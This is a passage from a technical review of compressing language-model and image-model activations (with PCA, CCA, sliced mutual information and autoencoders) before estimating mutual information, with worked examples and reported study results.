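| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 86.4% | 39.8% | 86.6% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Random guessing would average about 35% accuracy on these tasks. A linear probe can therefore extract almost no information about the labels from the first component, and removing that component does not reduce accuracy. This is very close to the three-variable example, but not identical, because the variance shares are for single tokens and the probes use averages over up to 64 tokens.

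The added loss shows that the models depend heavily on this component. In GPT-2 and Llama, however, setting the component to its average value at each token position eliminates nearly all of the damage. The later layers need a huge value at the first token, but that value hardly changes from text to text, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. Damage to a model's output measures what the later layers causally rely on, so it can be large for a direction that carries almost no information about the text.

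The first component is sometimes informative. Delisle and Tan also predicted surprisal, which measures how unlikely the model considered the token that came next. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component alone explained 32% of the variance in surprisal, the rest of the vector 19%, and the whole vector 55%. Dropping the first component, which would be harmless if Y were a news topic, would therefore lose information if Y were surprisal.

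### Keeping only the leading components

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept the leading components and deleted the rest. In GPT-2, again on Wikipedia text, two of the 768 directions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto eight directions kept about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441, which is an increase in loss of 6.2 bits per token. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 524 with 64 directions and 99% of the variance, and 145 with 256 directions and 99.9% of the variance. Even at 145, the loss was 1.6 bits per token higher than the unmodified model's.

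GPT-2 clearly uses the discarded directions, but the added loss is a poor estimate of how much information they hold, because the later blocks were not trained on projected activations and errors build up from one block to the next. Salfati observed this build-up when replacing whole blocks with linear approximations. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 1.7, whereas five successive replacements raised it by 151. A mutual information estimator avoids this problem because it works directly on the projected vectors, without passing them through later blocks.

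Salfati also added a little noise along each component and found that the model was about equally sensitive to all of them. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. This doesn't follow, because if sensitivity is equal everywhere, importance is exactly as concentrated as variance. The projections are better evidence of how importance is distributed.

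Salfati also tested Mistral 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. He compared the 128 leading principal components with the 128 directions that CCA selected for their correlation between block 15 and the final block. The two sets overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%, so high variance barely predicted which directions CCA would select.

This result is weaker than it looks. The calibration set had only 8,192 tokens, for two vectors of 4,096 coordinates each. With so few samples, plain CCA finds near-perfect correlations even between unrelated vectors. Salfati's version includes a penalty that reduces this effect, but some of the selected directions may still be noise, and noise would also overlap with the principal components at about the chance rate. Two sets of directions can also overlap little and still carry much of the same information. The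 CCA directions predicted the final block with an R² (the share of variance explained) only 23% higher than that of the principal components. If that is a relative difference, the principal components did about four-fifths as well despite the tiny overlap.

### Signals in low-variance directions

Massive activations are a problem mainly when the sample includes all the tokens of a text. Many studies use only one position, such as the last token of a question. The variance is then much less concentrated, but a signal can still lie outside the leading components.

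In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether activations reveal when a model learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six data sets in turn, each about different people under invented names, and then asked the model what each name meant. At layer 13 of 16, a linear probe on the last token classified names as coming from the first or sixth stage with over 90% accuracy. The test names were not used to train the probe.

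In a model fine-tuned in two stages, the first principal component explained less than 7% of the variance, and the first ten together explained less than 30%. The two stages overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components, so a two-component PCA code would lose most or all of the information that distinguishes them. Longer codes can't be judged from this plot, and 20 or 50 components might keep that information. Keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance would take far more than ten here, so the information is mainly at risk when a small sample forces the code to be short.

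A probe score is a measure of decodability, but it does set a minimum for mutual information. The probe's guess is a function of the activation, so by the data processing inequality it cannot share more information with the label than the activation does. For two equally common classes and 90% accuracy on new samples, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

I(activation; label) ≥ 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

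where H(0.1) is the entropy of a variable with probabilities 10% and 90%. A low score sets no maximum, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured the variance along the probe's own direction. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets of true and false statements and trained a linear probe for each set on the last token's activations at layer 25 of 32. The probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and 29% for pairs of such facts. It accounted for only 1.0% for one-step sums and only 3.3% for statements about how many of two cities lie in a country.

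The smallest shares, 0.7% and 0.5%, were for two-step and three-step arithmetic. We can conclude little from them, because the probes for those tasks were weak and their directions may not capture whatever the model computes. One-step arithmetic is better evidence that a short code can miss truth, since its probe worked well. A direction at right angles to the probe's held 33% of the variance in that data set, so a one-component code would mostly record something other than truth. But 1.0% is still about 40 times the average share of a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a code of moderate length could well retain it.

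These shares also depend on the choice of statements. Each set uses one sentence pattern, and half of its statements are false, so truth accounts for an unusually large part of the variation. In ordinary text, where topic, grammar and style vary too, the same direction would probably account for a much smaller share.

### Belief states in hidden Markov models

The best evidence in favour of PCA comes from Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, given the symbols so far.

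Dai and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the belief state from the first k principal components of the model's 2,048-dimensional activations. The probes stopped improving at about 64 to 128 components, or 3 to 6% of the total. A handful of components was enough when the sequences were fairly predictable, but noisier symbols required more. Probes limited to a few components did worst in the middle layers, where the belief state is spread over many directions.

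They also tested whether the model uses this information. Replacing just the first eight components with those from another sequence shifted the model's prediction towards the one appropriate to that sequence. In the earliest layers, however, a probe could sometimes read the belief state even though replacing the whole vector had no such effect. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the replacement failed entirely although the probe scored well. Like the probe score, mutual information measures how much can be learned from a vector, not whether later layers use it.

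A probe may stop improving before a code has all the information. For two jointly Gaussian variables, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to 3.3 bits of mutual information and an R² of 0.999 to 5.0 bits. These R² values are almost indistinguishable on a plot, but the second corresponds to about 50% more information.

The setting also favors PCA more than most. The sequences contain at most eight different symbols and no topic, grammar or style, so few other features compete with the belief state for variance. Even so, 64 components are too many for the usual second step, the KSG estimator, which was already unreliable with 13 coordinates per vector in tests by Gowri and colleagues. PCA can keep nearly everything a probe can read in this case, but it needs too many components for KSG unless the sequences are easy.

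### Removing outliers, standardising and whitening

The simplest remedy for massive activations is to leave out the tokens that have them. Delisle and Tan found that skipping the first token reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% because outliers also occur at other positions. Leaving out every token whose activation vector exceeds a length limit removes those as well. In tests on another set of Qwen activations, limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed only about 0.8% of the tokens at early and middle layers.

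Leaving out tokens changes the population, so it can change the true mutual information slightly. Let S record whether a token is an outlier, and let p be the share of outliers. S is a function of X, so the chain rule gives

I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + (1 − p) · I(X;Y | ordinary tokens) + p · I(X;Y | outliers)

With p = 1.4%, the first term is at most 0.11 bits. If Y is a ten-class label, the values for ordinary tokens and for all tokens differ by at most about 0.15 bits. Removing coordinates or components is riskier because every token then loses any information about Y that only they contain, as with surprisal in Llama.

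Without the outliers, the leading components no longer hold nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan set the first component aside and found that, in nine models, the next 64 components left between 34 and 74% of the remaining variance unexplained. A code of ten numbers must therefore drop most of the ordinary variation between tokens, and whether it preserves the dependence on Y has to be checked separately for each Y.

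Another remedy is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening first rotates the vector onto its principal components, then divides each component by its standard deviation, which leaves equal variance in every direction. As long as no variance is zero, both maps are invertible, so they change which directions PCA keeps but not the true mutual information. If a researcher also adds noise to make mutual information finite, the order of steps matters. Noise of a fixed size obscures different details depending on whether it is added before or after rescaling, so the noisy vector's mutual information with Y can differ.

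Standardising works poorly while outliers are still in the sample. In the earlier example, outliers 500 units away give a coordinate a standard deviation of about 59. If ordinary tokens vary by 1 unit along it, standardising reduces that variation to 0.017, and PCA will probably discard it. Removing the outliers before standardising works better.

Standardised PCA also gives more weight to signals that are repeated across coordinates. If 100 coordinates all copy one signal, that signal forms a component with variance 100, while a signal in a single independent coordinate has variance 1. The 100 copies contain no more information than one copy, but PCA keeps the repeated signal first, even if only the independent signal is related to Y.

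Whitening removes this bias, but it gives every direction the same variance, so PCA can no longer rank directions. It also scales up the smallest components, which may be mostly noise, to match the largest. Whitening is therefore useful for compression only if the next step selects directions by their relation to Y.

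## Linear projections chosen for dependence, or at random

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) whitens both variables and then ranks each direction of X by how strongly it correlates with its best match in Y.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Let Σ_X and Σ_Y be the covariance matrices of X and Y. Let Σ_XY be their cross-covariance, whose (i, j) entry is the average of XᵢYⱼ after subtracting the means. Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, give the solution in closed form:

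1. Whiten both variables, by multiplying X by Σ_X^(−1/2) and Y by Σ_Y^(−1/2).
2. Compute the cross-covariance of the whitened variables, T = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2).
3. Take the singular value decomposition of T. This gives pairs of directions, one in X and one in Y, with a singular value ρᵢ for each pair, from largest to smallest.
4. Project the whitened variables onto the first k pairs.

The singular value ρᵢ is the correlation between the two projections in pair i, and projections from different pairs are uncorrelated. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so each pair adds its own share of information:

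I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²)

The sum includes every pair, and there are as many pairs as coordinates in the shorter vector. The formula is exact because whitening and rotation are invertible.

In the example where PCA kept 99% of the variance and none of the information, Y has a correlation of 0.9 with X₂ and none with X₁, so T = (0, 0.9). Its only nonzero singular value is 0.9, and the matching direction is X₂. The formula gives 1.2 bits, which is all the information PCA lost. Tsur and colleagues show that, for Gaussian data, PCA selects the k-dimensional projection with the highest entropy, while CCA selects the pair of projections with the highest mutual information.

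CCA detects only linear dependence. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested the formula on vectors with ten coordinates and practically unlimited samples. It matched the true value on Gaussian data but failed once they cubed Y. For a single Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.9, cubing Y lowers the correlation to 0.70, so the formula gives 0.48 bits instead of 1.2. The error comes from estimation, not compression, since cubing is invertible and the codes still share all 1.2 bits. Running KSG on the codes instead would fix it. The formula can also give too high a value. If X and Y are the same coin flip, they share one bit, but the formula gives infinity because their correlation is 1.

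In other cases the codes themselves lose the relevant information. In the earlier example, X is two fair coin flips and Y records whether they match. Neither flip correlates with Y, so T is zero and CCA scores every direction equally. It may return the first flip alone, which is independent of Y, and then no estimator can recover the one bit of information that X carries about Y.

With too few samples, CCA finds false correlations, which can make the estimate too high. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that correlation matrices are reliable only when dimensions are far fewer than samples. For two independent Gaussian vectors with 100 coordinates each and 1,000 samples, the largest sample correlation CCA finds is about 0.6, and the formula summed over all 100 pairs returns about 8 bits instead of zero. Once X and Y together have as many coordinates as there are samples, CCA always finds a perfect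 correlation. Choosing the directions on one part of the data and estimating on the rest removes the false dependence but doesn't improve the directions, so the codes may miss real dependence and the estimate may be too low.

### Searching for the most informative projections

Tsur and colleagues maximise mutual information instead of correlation. Their max-sliced mutual information is the highest value of I(AᵀX; BᵀY) over all matrices A and B with k orthonormal columns. It is the true mutual information between the best k-dimensional linear codes, so I(X;Y) minus this value is the smallest compression gap such codes can achieve. In the coin example, one direction is enough because the sum of the two flips determines Y. The sum is 0 or 2 when the flips match and 1 when they don't.

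The best projections have no closed form outside special cases. Tsur and colleagues train the two projections together with a critic, the network whose scores give the estimate. They prove that for fixed k the error can shrink like 1/√n with n samples if training finds the best projections and critic. Like CCA, the search can fit coincidences in the sample, so the final estimate needs separate data.

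For Gaussian variables, the solution is the same as CCA's, and the value is the sum of the first k terms of the formula, so it omits all later pairs. If X and Y share 100 pairs of coordinates, each with a correlation of 0.9, the total is 83 nats, but the value is 0.83 nats for k = 1 and 8.3 for k = 10. The value can even fall when the mutual information rises. If the correlations of two pairs change from 0.9 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.8, the total grows from 0.83 to 1.02 nats, while the value for k = 1 drops from 0.83 to 0.51. A low max-sliced value can therefore mean either that the dependence is weak or that it is spread over many pairs.

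### Averaging over random projections

Sliced mutual information avoids the search for directions. Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, define it as the average of I(θᵀX; φᵀY) over directions θ and φ drawn independently and uniformly at random. To estimate it, one draws m pairs of directions, projects the n samples onto each pair, runs an ordinary mutual information estimator on the resulting pairs of scalars, and averages the m estimates.

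The average error is at most M/(2√m) + δ(n), where M is the highest mutual information between any pair of projections and δ(n) is the error of the estimator for single numbers. The number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially with dimension, and the method requires no training.

Sliced mutual information is also zero only if X and Y are independent. If every projection of X is independent of every projection of Y, the characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the joint distribution) splits into a factor for X and a factor for Y, so the joint distribution does too. This argument requires the directions for X and Y to be chosen separately. Goldfeld and Greenewald give the example X = (X₁, X₂) and Y = (X₂, −X₁) with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Y is X rotated by a right angle, yet projecting both onto the same direction always gives independent variables.

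Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *k-Sliced Mutual Information*, extend sliced mutual information to random k-dimensional projections. They tested whether it could be used to distinguish independent vectors from dependent ones that share a signal of two to four dimensions hidden among up to 50 coordinates. The sliced tests worked well in high dimensions, where tests based on ordinary mutual information failed. *InfoAtlas* (2026), a pretrained network that estimates mutual information for new data without further training, switches to k-dimensional slices for vectors with more than 20 coordinates.

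### The critique by Semenenko and colleagues

Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, work out a case where mutual information and sliced mutual information both have exact formulas. X and Y are Gaussian vectors with d coordinates of variance 1. Coordinate i of X has correlation ρ with coordinate i of Y, and all other pairs of coordinates are independent. The mutual information is −(d/2) ln(1 − ρ²) nats, and the sliced value is close to ρ²/(2d) when d is large.

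| Coordinates d | Correlation ρ | Mutual information (nats) | Sliced mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 83 | 0.0041 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 830 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 196 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | approaching 1 | infinite | 0.0051 |

The values are tiny because X and Y are projected onto independent random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in 100 dimensions. The inner product of two such directions is typically about 0.1, so when ρ = 0.9 the projections have a correlation of about 0.09 and share about 0.004 nats. Projecting X and Y onto the same direction would give 0.83 nats, whichever direction was used.

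In the first three rows, the mutual information grows in proportion to d while the sliced value shrinks like 1/d. A theorem by Goldfeld and colleagues predicts this decay for Gaussian data. They also showed that the error from using a limited number of random directions shrinks as dimension grows. The estimator's error on each pair of projections need not shrink, however. A bias of 0.01 nats would be irrelevant next to the mutual information of 83 nats, but it is more than twice the sliced value, and averaging over more directions doesn't remove it. Larger slices help only partly. With k = 10 and d = 100, the same theorem gives a sliced value of about 0.4 nats, whereas the best ten pairs share 8.3 nats.

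The last two rows show saturation. At 100 coordinates, making Y an exact copy of X raises the sliced value only from 0.0041 to 0.0051. Layers of different widths saturate at different values, so Semenenko and colleagues conclude that sliced values are not comparable between them. They found the same saturation and 1/d decay in simulations with three non-Gaussian distributions, all built from independent pairs of coordinates. With k-dimensional slices, the saturation remained even at k = d − 1.

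The sliced value also doesn't distinguish a little dependence from a lot. Suppose Y is a single number with a correlation of 0.9 with one of the 100 coordinates of X. The mutual information is then 0.83 nats, a hundredth of what it was, but the sliced value is unchanged at 0.0041, because a random direction overlaps with one fixed coordinate just as much as with another random direction.

Repeating coordinates, however, raises the sliced mutual information. If we replace every coordinate of X with a copy of the first one, and do the same to Y, the mutual information falls from 83 to 0.83 nats. But the sliced value rises from 0.0041 to 0.83 nats, because every projection of a vector of identical coordinates is a multiple of that coordinate.

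Semenenko and colleagues show that this preference can reverse a practical choice. They took five nearly identical Gaussian coordinates and either whitened them or standardised them, which leaves them nearly identical. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and estimated the information shared by the clean and noisy vectors. The KSG estimate was higher after whitening (7.5 nats) than after standardising (3.0 nats). (The true value after whitening is 11.5 nats, but KSG cannot exceed 8.8 with their settings.) Sliced mutual information gave the opposite order, with 0.14 nats after whitening and 1.8 after standardising. When they trained an encoder to maximise sliced mutual information on images of digits, its two-number codes collapsed within ten epochs.

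### Is it a measure of accessible information?

Sliced mutual information violates the data processing inequality, because copying a coordinate of X raises it even though no function of X can add information about Y. Goldfeld and Greenewald pointed this out with a simpler example. Let X consist of two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let Y be a copy of the first, and multiply the second by a. The sliced value is log₂(1 + 1/a) bits, which is 1 bit for a = 1, 3.5 bits for a = 0.1 and 0.14 bits for a = 10, even though the rescaling is invertible. An irrelevant coordinate with a large variance, such as a massive activation, can therefore mask the others, much as it does in PCA.

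Goldfeld and Greenewald regard the violation as an advantage. A deep network cannot add information about a label, but its later layers make the label easier to read, and a useful measure should reflect that. In one of their experiments, X and Y were images from the same randomly chosen class, either zeros or ones, so they shared up to 1 bit. After a random linear map to ten numbers, the sliced value was 0.075 bits. After a map trained to maximise it, the value was 0.68 bits, compared with 0.029 when the two images were unrelated. They also warn that sliced mutual information is a different measure of dependence and not a proxy for mutual information, since the two can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. In *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization*, Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023) apply the idea to neural networks. They argue that the sliced value between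 features and labels measures usable information and reflects geometric properties, such as the margin between classes, that mutual information does not capture.

Semenenko and colleagues accept that sliced mutual information is a separate measure but dispute what it measures. They argue that a change in the sliced value may come from dependence, repetition or dimension, and that the value alone cannot distinguish between them. Their Gaussian example supports this. With ρ = 0.9, a linear prediction of each coordinate of Y from its partner in X explains 81% of the variance, so the information is very easy to extract, yet the sliced value is close to zero. The defence is more convincing for narrower uses, such as following one layer of fixed width and scale during training, or testing for a shared signal of a few dimensions. Even there, a change may come from repetition. Semenenko and colleagues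 also report, in their 2026 conference slides, that when they repeated the original independence tests, small modifications made the sliced version fail where ordinary mutual information succeeded.

### Replacing random directions with learned ones

In *RADAR*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". They expected random directions to dilute whatever a model's activations contain about the task, so they took directions from a probe instead, a small network with one hidden layer trained to classify a fact as valid or invalid from the activation at the last token. They used KSG to estimate the mutual information between each hidden unit's output and the true label, then averaged over the units. On WN18RR, a set of facts about word meanings, this average was 62.9% higher for their training method than for ordinary fine-tuning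 on facts written out as text.

Xue and colleagues describe this as an increase in the task-relevant mutual information of the activations, but the total cannot have grown that much. Half of the test facts are valid, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe on the ordinarily fine-tuned model was already 92.5% accurate, so by Fano's inequality that model's activations carried at least 0.62 bits about the label. The total could therefore have risen by at most about 62%, and only if the new activations determined every label. The new probe was 95.3% accurate.

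The 62.9% figure describes the average hidden unit. That average can rise because more units carry the same signal, so it is still biased toward repetition. For example, if ten of 100 units each share 0.5 bits with the label and the others share nothing, the average is 0.05 bits. If all 100 units were copies of one informative unit, the average would be 0.5 bits, but the activations might contain no more information than before. Each model also has its own probe, so the two averages come from different sets of directions.

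With learned directions, an average of zero no longer guarantees independence, because a poorly trained probe can have uninformative hidden units even when the activations determine the label. Learned directions also bring back the risk of false dependence, which random directions avoid, so the average is reliable only when computed on facts that were not in the probe's training data.

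## Autoencoders trained on each variable separately

Linear projections use more dimensions than necessary when the data lie on a curve or a curved surface, such as the spiral for which PCA needs two components. A nonlinear autoencoder can learn coordinates along the curve or surface. Its encoder and decoder are neural networks trained together to reconstruct X as closely as possible. To estimate I(X;Y), one trains an autoencoder on samples of X and another on samples of Y, then runs an estimator on the pairs of codes. Each encoder is trained without the other variable, so the same code of X can be used with any Y.

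### When compression loses nothing

Compression loses no mutual information if the encoder is one-to-one on the data, meaning that no two vectors that occur share a code. The encoder may merge vectors that never occur, which is how it can reduce thousands of coordinates to a few without loss. Butakov and colleagues derive this condition from their theorem about maps from a short vector to a longer one. They apply the theorem to the encoder's inverse, which maps each code back to its original vector and must be piecewise smooth and nowhere degenerate.

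The proof compares two entropies. Let ξ be the code and X = f(ξ), where f undoes the encoder. Around each ξ, f stretches a small patch of the code space by some factor α(ξ). (In terms of the matrix J of partial derivatives of f, α = √det(JᵀJ).) Stretching a patch by α divides the density there by α, which adds ln α to the entropy. Hence

h(X) = h(ξ) + E[ln α(ξ)]

h(X|Y) = h(ξ|Y) + E[ln α(ξ)]

The added term is the same in both lines because the stretching depends only on ξ, and averaging ln α(ξ) within each value of Y and then over Y gives its overall average. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels this term and leaves I(X;Y) = I(ξ;Y). For example, if f evenly stretches an interval into a curve three times as long, both entropies rise by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats and their difference stays the same. The entropies of X are measured along the curve or surface because X has no density in the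 full space.

A code can be too short even if it has as many numbers as the data have intrinsic dimensions. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, but any continuous function that assigns a number to each point on it gives some pairs of points the same number.

### Reconstruction error and information

Perfect reconstruction would prove that the encoder is one-to-one. If two different vectors had the same code, the decoder would return the same output for both, and at least one reconstruction would be wrong. In practice, training achieves only a low average error, which doesn't guarantee that different vectors have different codes.

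Let X be a random whole number from 1 to 100, plus or minus 0.01 with equal probability, and let Y be the sign of that offset. If an encoder rounds X to the nearest whole number, a decoder can still reconstruct X with more than 99.9999% of its variance explained. But the code has no mutual information with Y, while X has one bit. The code already has as many dimensions as X, so adding more would not necessarily help.

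A large error can also be harmless, as with the earlier PCA code that left 20% of the variance unexplained but kept all the information about Y.

### Discarding noise

Real activations rarely lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface, so Butakov and colleagues also consider noisy data. Let the recorded vector consist of a clean part X and a remainder Z, and let C = f(X,Z) be its code. Suppose a decoder can recover X exactly from C. Then

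I(X;Y) ≤ I(C;Y) ≤ I((X,Z);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) + h(Z) − h(Z|X,Y)

1. X is a function of the code, so by the data processing inequality the code has at least as much information about Y as X does.
2. The code is a function of the recorded vector, so it has at most as much information as that vector.
3. By the chain rule, the recorded vector has I(Z;Y|X) more information than X alone. This is at most the information that Z shares with the pair (X,Y), which is h(Z) − h(Z|X,Y).

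The compression gap is I((X,Z);Y) − I(C;Y), so it is also at most h(Z) − h(Z|X,Y), a form that Butakov and colleagues give in their conference slides. If Z is independent of X and Y jointly, this bound is zero, so the code loses no information about Y, whatever the encoder does with Z.

Dropping a variable can lose information about Y even if that variable is independent of Y, as the earlier example of two coin flips shows. Let the flips X and Z be 0 or 1, and let Y = X xor Z, which is 1 when they differ. Z alone has no information about Y, yet dropping it reduces the mutual information with Y from 1 bit to 0. This loss is consistent with the inequality, since Z has 1 bit of entropy and none once X and Y are known. But a test for dependence between Z and Y would not detect it.

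Joint independence is sufficient but not necessary. The steps above show that the gap is at most I(Z;Y|X), so it is enough for Z to be independent of Y given X. For example, noise that grows with X depends on X, but it creates no gap if its only connection to Y is through X.

This applies to any trained autoencoder if we let X be its reconstruction and Z the reconstruction error, because the decoder always recovers the reconstruction from the code. The loss is then at most the information that the error adds about Y once the reconstruction is known. Butakov and colleagues use the same argument to obtain their PCA bound for a linear encoder and added Gaussian noise. To get a useful numerical bound for a nonlinear autoencoder, we would need to know how much of the error is pure noise.

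### A benchmark of synthetic images

To test the method, Butakov and colleagues generated pairs of images with known mutual information.

1. They drew pairs of Gaussian vectors with two or four coordinates each. Each coordinate of one vector correlates with one coordinate of the other, and the strength of the correlation sets the mutual information, from 0 to 10 nats.
2. They turned each vector into the parameters of a shape, and drew the shape as an image of 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. Two coordinates gave a blurred spot and four gave a rectangle. These maps are one-to-one, so the images have the same mutual information as the vectors.
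3. They trained one autoencoder on the 5,000 first images and another on their 5,000 partners.
4. They ran four classical estimators on the codes. Two estimate the density by placing a smooth bump on each sample. The other two are the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, which computes entropy from the distance to the nearest neighbour, and a weighted version that uses several neighbours to reduce bias.
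5. For comparison, they ran the same estimators on the shape parameters, which separates estimation error from losses in compression. They also ran MINE, an estimator that trains a critic, on the uncompressed images.

The weighted nearest-neighbour estimator did best on the codes and was more accurate than MINE on the raw images, although MINE's critic was about as complex as the autoencoders. The other classical estimators tended to overestimate or underestimate the mutual information.

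Without compression, the classical estimators failed even on smaller images. At 8×8 pixels, the two nearest-neighbour methods had mean squared errors of 66 and 75, or typical errors of 8 to 9 nats. Compressing with PCA first reduced the typical error of the weighted method to 1.3 nats at 8×8 and 0.8 nats at 16×16.

The autoencoder was only slightly better than PCA on the spots and rectangles, but clearly better on another data set designed to be highly curved. Most of the improvement on the shape images therefore came from having a short code, not from the encoder's ability to follow curves.

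#### How far the results generalise

The benchmark satisfies the theorem's assumption by design. It tests whether training on 5,000 images finds an encoder that is close to one-to-one, and whether an estimator can handle the distorted codes. It can't show whether the activations of a real network lie near a surface with two or four dimensions. The benchmark is also easy because every underlying coordinate of one image is paired with one in the other, so no unrelated variation takes up space in the code.

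*Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) repeated tests on such images and attributes the autoencoder's success to the data being "easily and almost losslessly compressed". It also ran the weighted estimator on uniformly distributed vectors that cannot be compressed, with true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats. The root-mean-square error was 1.0 nats with four coordinates per vector but 128 nats with eight. This estimator could therefore fail even after compression if the autoencoder needs eight numbers to avoid losing information.

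*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit of such benchmarks. One-to-one maps make the images complicated but don't change the form of the dependence, so images made from correlated Gaussians test only Gaussian dependence.

Their own tests include pairs of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The two photographs share only their class, so nearly all the variation in each is unrelated to the other. Critic-based estimators failed completely on the raw pixels. On 16-number codes, MINE was accurate to within 0.02 nats and KSG to within 0.01, for true values up to 2.3 nats. KSG probably worked with 16 coordinates because the codes form well-separated clusters. The weighted nearest-neighbour estimator, which was best on the synthetic shapes, had an error equal to the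 true value at every level, as if it always returned zero.

These codes came from a ResNet, a type of network common in image recognition, not from an autoencoder. Image-recognition networks usually learn to separate classes, and the class is what the paired photographs share. The result shows how much a good short code helps, but an autoencoder trained to reproduce pixels might use its 16 numbers to encode background and lighting.

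### Losing a shared signal

When a code is too short to keep everything, each autoencoder keeps what most reduces its own reconstruction error, so it tends to lose rare signals. Suppose an event occurs for 1% of inputs and shifts X by 10 units in a direction of its own. It adds a variance of 0.01 · 0.99 · 10² = 0.99. If the event also shifts Y, it contributes 0.08 bits to their mutual information. A hundred such independent events would contribute 8 bits. But if X also has ten directions with a variance of 10 each, all unrelated to Y, a linear autoencoder with a ten-number code keeps only those directions and loses all 8 bits. A nonlinear encoder can pack more into ten numbers, but training still favors the large unrelated directions.

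Both encoders must also keep a shared signal for it to contribute to the mutual information between the codes. If each encoder kept ten of the hundred events, and the two selections were independent, only about one event would appear in both codes. The codes would then share about 1% of the original variables' mutual information.

Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, tested the linear case. They generated pairs of vectors with 1,000 coordinates each, containing noise, one shared signal and one private signal per vector. When they kept one number per vector, PCA missed the shared signal whenever the private one was stronger. Increasing the sample from 300 to 3,000 did not help. Regularised CCA and partial least squares, which finds the projections with the highest covariance, both recovered the shared signal almost perfectly. With two numbers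 per vector, PCA could keep both signals, so it recovered the shared one. With 30 private signals, PCA performed poorly again, even when these were weaker than before.

They expect nonlinear methods to have similar difficulties, and they found that joint compression has the same advantage on nonlinear data made from images of digits. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) describes a nonlinear alternative that trains both encoders together to make their codes as informative about each other as possible.

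### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, whose codes are longer than the activation. Only a few of the numbers in a code, called features, are nonzero for any one input. Delisle and Tan train sparse autoencoders whose codes are four times as long as the activation, with at most 64 nonzero features. For GPT-2, this turns 768 coordinates into 3,072.

Such a code doesn't solve the sampling problem. Even a lossless code would give the estimator more coordinates than before. Counting only the nonzero coordinates doesn't help much, because there are more than 10¹³⁰ ways to choose 64 features out of 3,072. A trained network uses only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but 64 varying numbers are still far too many for a nearest-neighbour estimator.

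The reconstructions also lose some information. The table gives Delisle and Tan's measurements for five models. Added loss is the increase in the model's loss, in nats per token, from replacing the activation with its reconstruction. The last two columns give the average accuracy of linear probes on the four text classification tasks described earlier.

| Model | Unexplained variance | Unexplained outside first component | Added loss | Accuracy, full activation | Accuracy, best 20 features |
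|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14% | 0.08 | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28% | 0.24 | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 26% | 0.09 | 86.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 0.12 | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 22% | 0.08 | 86.4% | 79.8% |

The overall figures look excellent because the first principal component holds most of the variance and is easy to reconstruct. In Qwen, the autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside that component. Removing the first component before training and adding it back afterwards reduces the missed share from a third to 22%.

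Researchers sometimes treat such scores as a measure of information. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on image activations with 768 coordinates. It reports that the autoencoder explains 99.78% of the variance and concludes that the code "preserves most of the information from the original activations". The score doesn't establish this conclusion, though it may be true. In DINOv2, another image model, Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoder explained 98.7% of the variance but missed 34% of the variance outside the first component.

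A sparse code can be shortened by keeping only some of its features, but probe accuracy depends on which ones. Delisle and Tan chose the 20 features in the table by their mutual information with the label. With 20 random features instead, accuracy in these five models fell to between 45% and 48%, compared with about 35% for guessing. The 20 best features come much closer to the accuracy of the full activation, but finding them requires samples of Y, so the variables are no longer compressed separately.

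## Autoencoders trained to predict one variable from the other

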